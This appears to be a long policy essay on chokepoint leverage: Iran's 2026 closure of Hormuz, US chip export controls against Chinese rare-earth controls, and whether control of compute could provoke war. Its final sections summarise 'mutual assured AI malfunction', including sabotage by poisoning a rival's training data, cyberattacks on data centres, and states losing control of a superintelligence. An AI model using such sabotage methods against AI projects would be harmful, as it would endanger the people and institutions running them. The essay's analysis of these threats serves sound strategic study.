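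Neither side's claims fit these figures well. A Revolutionary Guard spokesman said the oil reaching buyers came from pipelines and emergency stocks. Pipelines explain part of it, but oil released from stocks in Asia or America wouldn't appear as a Gulf loading. US Central Command says it has protected tankers carrying 2 billion barrels of crude "in recent months". Kpler estimated that 11.1 million barrels a day passed through the strait in October, and at that rate 2 billion barrels would take six months.

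### Did holding the strait deter the attack?

It did not deter the attacks of 2025 or 2026, though it may have helped to prevent earlier ones.

Trump's answer to the Joint Chiefs shows how the threat failed. He thought that Iran was unlikely to close the strait even after an attack (a low q1 in the deterrence condition), and that the loss would be small because the navy could soon reopen it (a low L). Iran's restraint in earlier disputes made the first belief easier to hold. But in those disputes Iran had not lost its leader or faced a war that might bring down its government, so they were a poor guide to what it would do in 2026.

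The loss would also fall mostly on the Asian buyers and Arab exporters who depended on the strait, not on Israel or the United States. Cronin traces the strait's leverage to the Gulf's energy exports to Asia, so the strait is an indirect way to pressure Washington.

Suppose the port city has a distant ally that wants to attack the strait's controller. The attack would be worth 20 to the ally, while the city would lose 60 from a closure and the ally only 6. If attacking raises the chance of a closure by 70 percentage points, the ally expects to lose 4.2 and the city expects to lose 42. The ally attacks, even though the two together expect to lose far more than they gain. The city would be better off giving the ally something worth 16 to call off the attack. The threat could therefore still work if the city learned of the plan in time and had something the ally wanted.

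The United States bore some of the loss because its drivers pay the world price for oil. Asian countries faced fuel shortages and blackouts, which gave them a much stronger reason to avoid the war, but they had no say in whether to start it.

### Did closing it win concessions?

The closure won Iran concessions for about three weeks. The June memorandum gave Iran relief from oil sanctions and an end to the blockade. The blockade had been a response during the struggle over the strait, so lifting it only removed a new penalty. But permission to sell oil freely was a real gain, and Trump had failed to reopen the strait by force. Ferragamo quotes the defence writer Max Boot, who says many critics called the deal appeasement.

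The dependent countries made smaller concessions. Some negotiated passage for their own ships, and some shipowners apparently paid tolls. According to RUSI's *The US Blockade of Hormuz*, by May Iran was admitting ships case by case and its parliament was working on a law to formalise the tolls. Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026) warns that access to major straits may come to depend on political relationships rather than on a general right of passage.

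Iran hasn't been able to repeat its June success. Each side says the other broke its word. Trump complained that "we make a deal, and then they break the deal the next day," while Araghchi wants Washington to honour its earlier commitments first. Iran's conditions also include an end to the war on all fronts, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran talks*, and Washington can't deliver that unless Israel agrees. Iran could therefore close the strait again even if the United States kept all its own promises.

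Reopening the strait is also worth less to Washington than it was in March. Gulf News' *Gulf oil flows recover as Iranian exports are squeezed* cites Goldman Sachs estimates that Gulf oil flows fell to 5 or 6 million barrels a day that month and had recovered to 15 or 16 million by late August. Exports are now above 80 percent of normal, so Iran can offer to restore the remaining fifth or so, make insurance cheaper and end the attacks, but it is asking for much the same as before.

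### Did it provoke escalation?

The closure can't have caused the war, which had already started, but it gave the United States new reasons to keep fighting. In March, American aircraft began attacking Iranian boats, drones and missile sites along the coast. The July strikes followed attacks on ships.

The counter-blockade did Iran more lasting harm. Closing a passage usually disrupts the trade of the country that closes it, if that country also uses the passage. Iran had avoided this by closing the strait selectively, so its own tankers kept sailing while its neighbours' tankers waited. The American blockade ended that advantage. About 90 percent of Iran's crude export capacity is on a single island, Kharg, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions*, so the Navy had few departure points to watch. Arab News' *Hormuz shipping traffic falls to single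 digits, data shows* reports that Iranian crude exports stopped when the blockade resumed in July. By October, consumer prices in Iran were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and food prices had more than doubled.

Iran has become a dependent party in the strait it claims to control. Its deputy foreign minister calls the blockade an act of war and promises to "take any action necessary" to break it. Attacks on merchant ships rose from 16 in August and 14 in September to 37 in October and 33 in November, according to Kommersant's *Экспорт нефти из стран Персидского залива в ноябре достиг 80% от довоенного* (2026). The blockade may have provoked the increase, but it had already been in force for more than two months when attacks rose. Iran also had more targets by October because more tankers were crossing, and a country whose leverage is fading has a reason to use it soon.

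The countries that most needed the oil did not attack Iran. After a Chinese-owned tanker caught fire in May, China asked everyone involved to act prudently. The United States, which had the world's strongest navy and relatively little need for the strait, responded with force. The closure is therefore weak evidence that closing a chokepoint drives the countries that depend on it to war, and better evidence that it can draw a powerful outsider into a conflict or, as in this case, keep one there.

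### Did it speed up escorts and bypass routes?

American escorts improved greatly between May and the autumn. The first attempt lasted about two days, and Brookings' *A sinking feeling* notes that US forces could neither fully reopen the strait nor clear its mines. By late August, underwater drones had found more than 100 suspected mines, and contractors had dealt with them. O'Donnell, an analyst, told The Jerusalem Post that the Americans had bombed the coastal radars one by one so that tankers could slip through at night.

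Some shipowners reduced the danger by having tankers carry oil just outside the strait and pump it into other ships in the Gulf of Oman. The IEA credits these transfers with helping to raise oil flows through Hormuz by 3.7 million barrels a day, to 10.9 million, according to Gulf News' *Brent drops to $88, WTI at $79*. Iran evidently noticed the transfers, because it has added the tugboats used in them to its list of ships that break its rules.

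The protected route is still dangerous. Seventeen tankers were hit in the strait between 1 and 26 November. If the Navy assisted about 35 crossings a day throughout, roughly one tanker was hit for every fifty assisted crossings. The risk to a tanker was higher, since those crossings include other ships. The International Maritime Organization has confirmed at least 147 incidents and 26 deaths in and around the strait since the war began.

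Protecting shipping also costs far more than disrupting it. Chatham House's *The next Strait of Hormuz crisis could be even worse* (2026) points out that small boats, drones and simple missiles are cheap, while a long naval operation is expensive. Fortune (2026) described American forces in August as struggling with munitions and readiness.

Permanent ways around the strait are coming much more slowly. The pipelines in use today existed before the war, and Middle East Forum's *Iran Believes It Can Leverage Hormuz to Shape a Ceasefire* predicts that new routes will take years to negotiate and build. Producers elsewhere, led by the United States and Brazil, have moved faster. Between the start of the war and September, they added 2.3 million barrels a day, more than half of the 3.9 million still missing from Gulf exports in November. The closure did not cause all of this increase, because companies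 had planned some of the fields involved long before the war.

This doesn't help every buyer equally. In November, exports of refined fuels were still about a third below normal, while crude exports had recovered to 88 percent of their earlier level. Oil pipelines can't carry liquefied gas, and Qatar's Ras Laffan complex, which is inside the Gulf, normally makes about a fifth of the world's supply. Iran may therefore still have more leverage over gas buyers than the oil figures suggest.

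### Iran's strongest asset, or a fading one?

The strait is arguably Iran's best bargaining asset because Iran has lost so much else. Gulf News' *Control of vital oil waterway emerges as Iran’s substitute* describes how Iranian planners turned to Hormuz after the war depleted their missiles, drones and allied militias. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Must Not Rule the Strait of Hormuz* warns that Iran wants permanent control, with the power to tax traffic and refuse entry. Even with a badly damaged navy, Iran could hit more than thirty ships in a month.

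Two days after the first American blockade began, Foreign Affairs published *For Iran, Hormuz Is More a Weakness Than a Weapon* (2026), an early version of the opposite view. It argued that the blockade threatened the regime's grip on power. More analysts moved toward this view as oil began to flow again. In October, Sharifi's *Iran's Hormuz Leverage Is Fading, But It Isn't Gone* judged that Iran had become less able to disrupt shipping, although tankers still relied on American protection and costly workarounds. Brent fell to a three-month low of $88 in late November, during the second-worst month of attacks since August.

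Some of this disagreement comes from treating the power to do damage as the power to win concessions. Iran can clearly still do damage, but to win concessions it needs Washington to prefer meeting its conditions to living with that damage. Since July, Washington has preferred to escort tankers and wait. Iran can wait too, for now. RUSI's *Iran's Hormuz leverage wanes as US economic squeeze bites* (2026) includes an analyst's comment that the squeeze raises the risk of unrest, but that the war has made many Iranians more patient with their government.

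The best evidence to watch is the level of oil exports under sustained attack. If Iran keeps hitting thirty or more ships a month and exports stay above 80 percent of normal through the winter, the view that Iran's leverage is fading looks right. The last week of October gives some reason to doubt it, because Kpler estimated that crude passing through the strait fell to 7.3 million barrels a day, more than 40 percent below its pre-war level. If weeks like that become common, or if traffic collapses whenever the Navy sends fewer escorts, Iran's position is stronger than it looks from the monthly averages.

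An attack that shut a major bypass pipeline for months would strengthen Iran's bargaining position for the same reason. The terms of any settlement would be even more informative. If Washington lifts the blockade and the sanctions while Iran keeps its permits and fees, Iran will have gained from controlling the strait. If Iran reopens it just to get its own tankers moving, the American blockade will have proved more effective than Iran's closure.

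## Have chip export controls restrained China or spurred it on?

The United States and China control different chokepoints, unlike Iran and the United States, which each blocked the other's ships in the same strait. American export law applies to nearly all advanced AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, so each government can deny the other something it can't quickly replace.

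### Why AI chips are a chokepoint

Only a few companies can do each step in making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia designs most of these processors, with AMD a distant second, and TSMC manufactures most of them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML still has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that Nvidia once held as much as 95 percent of the Chinese market.

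Most chip manufacturing happens outside the United States, so Washington relies on law to control it. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan on a Dutch machine can therefore need an American licence before it goes to China.

In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets but refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also makes 94 percent of the world's permanent magnets, which go into electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

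Unlike oil, a chip keeps working for years after supplies are cut off, so the harm comes from falling behind. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a lab that could never add another chip would have half as much computing power as the leaders after six months, a quarter after a year and a sixteenth after two years. Because the loss starts near zero and grows over time, the dependent party has time to look for substitutes and never faces a date like the one Japan's planners gave the Emperor in 1941 for when the fuel would run out.

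### Moves and countermoves

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses sensitive exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed within the limits. A year later the bureau changed its measure from the speed of the connections between chips to performance density, roughly a chip's processing power for its size. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and placed new restrictions on more than 140 Chinese companies.

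China has responded in several ways, and not every step was retaliation for chip controls.

| Date | China's step | What came before it | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite | American and allied controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Retaliation |
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | The American package of that month | Retaliation |
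| April 2025 | Export licences for seven rare earths | New American tariffs | Retaliation over tariffs, then a lasting source of control |
| October 2025 | Controls on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | A wider American blacklist | Retaliation in timing, an independent aim in content |
| Late 2025 onwards | Limits on buying Nvidia's chips | American permission to sell some of them | Substitution |
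| June 2026 | Export controls on ten American firms | An American list of Chinese military companies | Retaliation |
| Late 2026 | Proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking | No single American step | Independent aim |

The ban of December 2024 is the clearest case of retaliation, because China announced it the day after the American package. The licences of April 2025 are a less clear case. President Trump's tariffs prompted them, but they applied to buyers everywhere, and China kept them after the tariff truce. Ford had to stop making one of its cars in Chicago because it ran out of magnets, according to Antena 3's *China produce 94% din magneții permanenți ai lumii*. Beijing can also use the licences to see who needs which metal and why, which is the surveillance advantage that Farrell and Newman described.

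On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist (the Entity List) to any company at least half owned by a listed one. China replied ten days later with six sets of regulations. Under the new rules, a firm outside China would need China's permission to export anything containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths, and China would refuse if the buyer was a foreign military. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) points out that China also copied the American rule on affiliates. Ten days is very little time to draft so many regulations, so China had probably prepared them already and was waiting for an occasion to issue them.

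Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software. At the end of October he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, and they agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and China suspended its October controls, both for a year. China also paused its December 2024 ban, and the average American tariff on Chinese goods fell from 57 to 47 percent.

CNA's *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China's commerce ministry openly described its controls on ten American firms as a response to Washington's list of Chinese military companies. One of the ten was MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, so China may also have wanted to slow American efforts to replace Chinese rare earths. Washington had similarly tried to hinder China's substitute for American chips in May 2025, when it issued guidance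 against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world. China called this an attempt at a global ban.

### The chips that Washington allowed and Beijing turned away

China has restricted purchases of chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower processor, to comply with the American limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. Beijing then discouraged companies from buying it, and by November had barred China's biggest technology firms from buying any of Nvidia's AI chips.

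In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to China, a much stronger chip that was still about 18 months behind the company's best. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such sales, but from 15 January 2026 they considered each application on its merits, under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen anyone using them remotely. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

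American officials seemed keen to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed his staff to approve licences faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May, ten Chinese firms had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, and buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). In July, Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived.

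China let in the first small deliveries in August, under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet firms obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China.

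Beijing had at least two reasons to hold back from buying American chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks it would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. Chinese officials also reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Their policy wavered too. In January they said they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, and in March they reportedly approved imports, before the guidance that discouraged buyers.

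### How much computing power China still gets

Official sales are a small part of the computing power that Chinese firms have obtained. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes the older methods, which included stockpiling chips before each new restriction, buying them through subsidiaries and black markets, and renting them from cloud companies. Tencent acknowledged in its own papers that it used two kinds of chip that the United States had banned from sale to China.

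Chips are still being smuggled into China. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were bringing computers with his company's chips into the country. The controls do little to prevent this. Ansari observes that they rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and whether it has moved through a third country, but provide no means of doing either.

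Renting chips abroad was probably a larger source of computing power. A Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any chips. Washington moved to stop this on 16 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with some exceptions.

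The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). Licensed sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year at the rate of the quarter to October. The offshore business was therefore perhaps five or six times as large as the licensed one, though the forecast may include customers in South-East Asia who have nothing to do with China.

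Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad give the American government more leverage than chips they buy, because it can't take back a chip in a Shenzhen warehouse but can still cut off access to one in Malaysia. The November rule can apply even to processors that a data centre installed before the rule took effect, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Washington has given up much of this leverage by using it, since Chinese firms that can no longer rent have one less reason to stay on good terms.

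### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The controls have increased demand for Chinese chips. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on processors it designed, and the AI company DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. These are more impressive signs than sales figures would be, because training is a demanding test for a new processor, with thousands having to work together for weeks. Alibaba and Tencent both told investors in the autumn of 2026 that Chinese labs would have to rely increasingly on domestic chips.

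It is less clear that Chinese factories can make enough. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That figure is old, and Kessler's agency had an interest in showing that the controls worked. But it is a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong, and each H200 is more powerful than a Huawei chip. Nvidia's disappearance from the Chinese market doesn't show that its rivals caught up either, because if Beijing bars the leading brand, Chinese chipmakers' share rises to nearly 100 percent even if their output stays the same.

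The gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret because the Chinese ones have used so much American hardware. In November 2024 Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, which matched the best openly available American models on several tests. Tencent had trained it on Nvidia's H20 chips, which were legal at the time. Technopolis News asserts that every leading Chinese model in 2026 shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, though it doesn't describe the signs. If it is right, a small gap would mean that the controls leaked, and would be little evidence of what China could do if they hadn't.

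Gupta and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Hunyuan-Large, arguing that controls on hardware were futile because better software could make up for weaker chips. It can, but American labs can use the same methods, particularly when Chinese companies publish them, and run them on more chips. Efficient software therefore helps a lab remain competitive, but it closes the gap only if the leaders fail to copy it.

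Simple arithmetic suggests that denying China chips delays it longer when the leaders' own computing is growing more slowly, which is not how either side usually presents it. If the leaders' computing doubles every six months, a Chinese lab with a quarter as much is two doublings behind, so it reaches any given level a year later. If controls halved its share to an eighth, the delay would grow by only six months, to 18 months. If the leaders' computing instead doubled once a year, the lab with a quarter as much would be two years behind.

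The November rule is a better test of the controls than the previous four years were. The latest restrictions have reportedly already slowed the development of some Chinese models. If Chinese models fall further behind during 2027 as labs switch to Huawei's and Alibaba's chips, Chinese AI was relying on leaks in the controls. If the new Qwen and DeepSeek models keep pace, Chinese chips are better or more plentiful than American officials have assumed.

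### Deny the chips or sell them?

Supporters of denying China chips want to keep American AI ahead for as long as possible, above all in military uses. Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's economy and armed forces. Supporters of denial argue that Chinese labs will take every chip they can get, and that fewer chips mean weaker or later models. They also expect China to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, so they think sales would speed up Chinese AI without slowing Chinese chipmaking.

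Huang has argued the opposite for years. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He argues that if Chinese firms can buy a good American chip, they will write their software for it, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to improve. Kessler made a similar argument in January 2026, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen American technology. Huang's company would profit from selling to China, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. If the argument is right, permitted chips will sell and China will put less effort into replacing them.

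Chinese companies behaved much as Huang expected, placing orders and buying $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter despite the obstacles. But the Chinese government turned most of the chips away and kept promoting its own chip industry, which is strong evidence against the idea that access to the chips alone would remove its reason to build one.

Chinese companies and their government can reasonably disagree about whether to buy American chips. Suppose American chips are worth 100 a year to a Chinese company, but only 50 in a year when a cut-off catches it unprepared. Chinese chips are worth 80 every year. If q0 is the chance of a cut-off when China has done nothing to provoke it, the American chips are worth 100 − 50 × q0 on average, and the company prefers them as long as q0 is below 40 percent. But each purchase of Chinese chips also pays for improvements that help other Chinese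 buyers. If those improvements are worth another 10 to the country, the government prefers Chinese chips once q0 is above 20 percent. Between 20 and 40 percent, the company wants to buy American chips and the government wants to stop it.

A better American chip changes this less than one might expect. If it were worth 110 in a normal year, Beijing would accept it only up to a q0 of 33 percent. Washington's record makes a low estimate of q0 hard to justify. It blocked the H20 and released it within about three months. It approved the H200 in January, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping it. Beijing couldn't have known in the spring that the shipments would stop, but it had good reason to suspect something similar.

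Huang's supporters can fairly answer that nobody has tested their policy. Washington offered the H200 only after three years of restrictions, in limited numbers, and required the chips to pass through American territory. Without the 2022 controls, China might have been content to keep buying American chips. Some evidence against this is that China's list of chokepoint technologies dates from 2018, four years before those controls. But American sanctions nearly bankrupted ZTE that same year, so even the list followed an American cut-off.

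Beijing's refusals are also awkward for the other side, because a government desperate for computing power wouldn't leave 600,000 good processors in Hong Kong. The condition that James describes may explain why they are there. If Beijing itself required companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, it was protecting Huawei from competition at home while Chinese firms still got computing power by using the chips abroad or renting others. The November rule makes that arrangement much harder. If Beijing now lets in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, that would suggest it can no longer be so selective.

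The two sides are also partly talking about different periods. Denying China chips can slow its labs this year while giving its chipmakers more customers and money over the next ten years. A policy that looks successful in 2026 might therefore leave the United States with less leverage in 2032. How much that matters depends on whether a lead in the next few years is worth more than leverage later, which can't be determined from the record of chip sales.

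### Two controllers, two chokepoints

If chips and rare earths work as exchanged hostages, each government should be reluctant to cut the other off. Deterrence failed at first in 2025, though that year's truce is often taken as proof that it works. Washington extended its blacklist through the affiliates rule in September despite China's control of rare earths, and China replied with its own controls in October despite American power over chips and software. The two governments stepped back only after each had shown what it could do. They then suspended the affiliates rule and the October controls for a year, a direct trade of one cut-off for another. The deal also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of soybeans, so the threat to mineral supplies may not fully explain the truce.

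The H200 decision is weaker evidence of Chinese leverage. Trump presented it as an agreement with Xi, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out. China probably wouldn't have used its strongest leverage to get a product it didn't want, so months of lobbying by Nvidia seems a more likely cause.

November 2026 offers better evidence about deterrence, because by then both governments knew what the other could do. Washington issued its rule on rented computing two days before Trump flew to Shenzhen to meet Xi. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Yet eight days after the rule, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It had already extended the pause on the October controls.

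China's restraint makes sense if a full response would hurt it more than the new rule does. Suppose the rule does China 10 units of harm. Restoring the rare-earth controls would do the United States 30 units of harm, but it would also end the truce, and American retaliation would do China another 40. China is better off accepting the rule. Washington can work this out too, and may take another small step later. A threat large enough to prevent a complete break of the truce is too drastic to carry out over a minor breach. The stronger state in Fearon's model takes its neighbour's territory in the same way, one slice at a time.

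Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing is holding back because it regards Trump as its best hope against officials who want tougher controls, and doesn't want to spoil that relationship (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). This explanation and the previous one could both be true, but if hers matters more, the restraint may not last beyond Beijing's good relations with Trump.

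China can answer small steps without ending the truce by keeping its retaliation small, as it did in June when it singled out ten companies, or by suspending its export restrictions for shorter periods. The suspensions of 2025 lasted about a year, but the new ones run only until 10 January 2027 for the October controls and 27 January for the minerals ban. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that the second date roughly matches the end of the tariff deal. Beijing can therefore reconsider within weeks if Washington goes further, for instance by imposing the 20 percent tariff it said in late November that it was planning.

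A suspension also doesn't mean that supplies have returned to normal. The April 2025 licence requirements and the ban on sales to the American military remain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States about 75 percent below their level before the controls (HeadTopics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示*). In the first half of 2026 they were only about 20 percent below the 2022–2024 average, according to customs figures cited by the Ukrainian broadcaster Channel 24. The two figures may cover different metals or periods. In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, urged China to carry out its promises "fully and immediately", which suggests he thought it was still holding something back.

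Meanwhile, each side is trying to make the other's threat useless. The Pentagon will buy fewer Chinese minerals for weapons from January 2027, and it has put about $174 million into a gallium plant in Australia. It is still far from replacing Chinese supplies. UA.News' *Pentagon to restrict Chinese minerals for weapons* cites a study that found four critical minerals in more than 28,000 components of American weapons. Manufacturers say that approving new sources may take up to two years.

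Two years is the time needed to approve a supplier that already exists. Building a new one can take much longer, as Japan found after 2010. If two years were enough to replace Chinese suppliers, China's hold over American weapons would weaken before China could replace ASML's machines, which forecasters don't expect before 2030. Beijing would then have a reason to use that hold while it still worked.

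## Could control of compute invite an attack?

A government might use force over computing power for two reasons. It might have lost its supply of chips and want to seize another, as Japan seized Dutch oil. It would then have to capture factories that still work. Or it might fear that a rival's computing power will soon give the rival a lasting advantage, in which case it would only have to wreck the rival's factories or data centres.

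Chip controls can give China two reasons to attack, because they deny it chips and help the United States pull ahead. Selling China more chips would weaken both reasons, but it would also make the United States lose its lead sooner, which might give Washington a reason to attack.

### Taiwan's silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip factories protect it from invasion. The phrase can mean that China holds back because its industry needs the chips, or that the United States would defend the island because American industry needs them.

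A war would probably stop the factories from supplying anyone. If Pham and Scholten are right that an occupying army could not run them, invading would be a poor way for China to regain its supply. But that would not deter a government that wants to deprive its rival of chips.

China could also blockade Taiwan instead of invading it. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a blockade could halt the chip factories without damaging them. China could then offer to let fuel in again in return for political concessions. The factories that were supposed to restrain China would then give it leverage over Taiwan and TSMC's customers.

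Suppose Taiwan's chips are worth 50 a year to China and 200 to the United States, and an invasion would certainly stop production. Suppose also that China counts every 10 the United States loses as a gain of 2 for itself, because its relative position improves. If China can buy the chips freely, it would lose 50 and gain 40 by invading, so the factories are a small reason not to invade. If export controls already deny China chips worth 40, it would lose only the remaining 10 and still gain 40, so the factories become a reason to invade.

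Moving production out of Taiwan would give China less reason to attack the factories there, but it would also give the United States less reason to defend them. If the United States made half of these chips at home, it would lose 100 instead of 200 in an invasion, and China's gain would fall to 20. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends more American production so that a crisis over Taiwan would do less harm.

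These sums leave out the other costs of a war, which would be much larger than the value of the chips. A change in chip supply would therefore matter only if China was already close to invading. History doesn't show how much the factories matter either. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it didn't invade the main island in the four decades before that. The difficulty of crossing the strait and the risk of war with the United States could explain its restraint in both periods. The idea of a silicon shield rests on an untested judgement about what Chinese leaders care about.

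### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors focus mainly on the fear of a rival's advantage. They consider a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its rivals would be in danger whether the state lost control of the system or kept control and used it to dominate them. The paper argues that these rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished.

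The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible forms of sabotage in order of escalation. A rival would start by spying. It might then use hackers or insiders to corrupt the training data, so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant with computer viruses, and then bomb the data centre itself. The final step would be to threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage.

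*Superintelligence Strategy* calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the "default" on the grounds that sabotaging a superintelligence project is much easier than protecting one. Burying a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it. A state that understood this would not try to build superintelligence alone, because it would expect to lose the project to sabotage.

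Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how likely sabotage is and how long the damage would last. Suppose a project costs 40 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage would destroy the project permanently, the state goes ahead only if it thinks the chance of sabotage is below 60 percent. If the state could instead rebuild within a year for another 15, and the delayed project would be worth 90, it would come out 35 ahead even if sabotage were certain, so the threat would not deter it.

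### Can the threat work?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM has nothing comparable. The closest equivalent in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. But companies are automating this research gradually. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents do so much of the engineering. A rival might not think it worth risking a crisis when machines do 60 or 70 percent of the research.

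Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make their thresholds known in advance. They also suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a data centre and report only whether it was following the rules. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage similarly distinguishes a threat against a state that has broken well-defined safety standards from a strike where no such standards exist.

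Agreed standards would assure a state that a harmless data centre was safe from attack, but governments would have to negotiate them. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way to get stability without long treaty talks. That advantage shrinks if the threats work only alongside inspections and agreed thresholds.

Hidden projects are another difficulty. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a threat to destroy data centres only works if outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. A government could hide its progress in AI to avoid sabotage, or exaggerate it to win concessions. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* mentions reports that the Soviet Union made its air force look bigger by flying the same planes over a parade more than once.

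*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, think spying would be easy, because a spy could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. They also expect satellites to spot a government project that gathered its chips in one desert compound. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that the security measures around such a project would concentrate it and make it easier to destroy in one attack.

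These arguments are partly about different kinds of race. A single government project would be a good target, but several companies with data centres across a continent would be much harder to stop. Timing also matters, because bombing a data centre destroys chips that are slow to replace, but a finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy and store elsewhere.

Escalation is harder to control if one side is far behind. Suppose the leader's data centres are worth 100 and its rival's are worth 30. If each destroys the other's, the leader loses more than three times as much, so the rival may welcome the exchange. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that the leader would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind. Such a threat makes escalation more dangerous and may be harder to believe.

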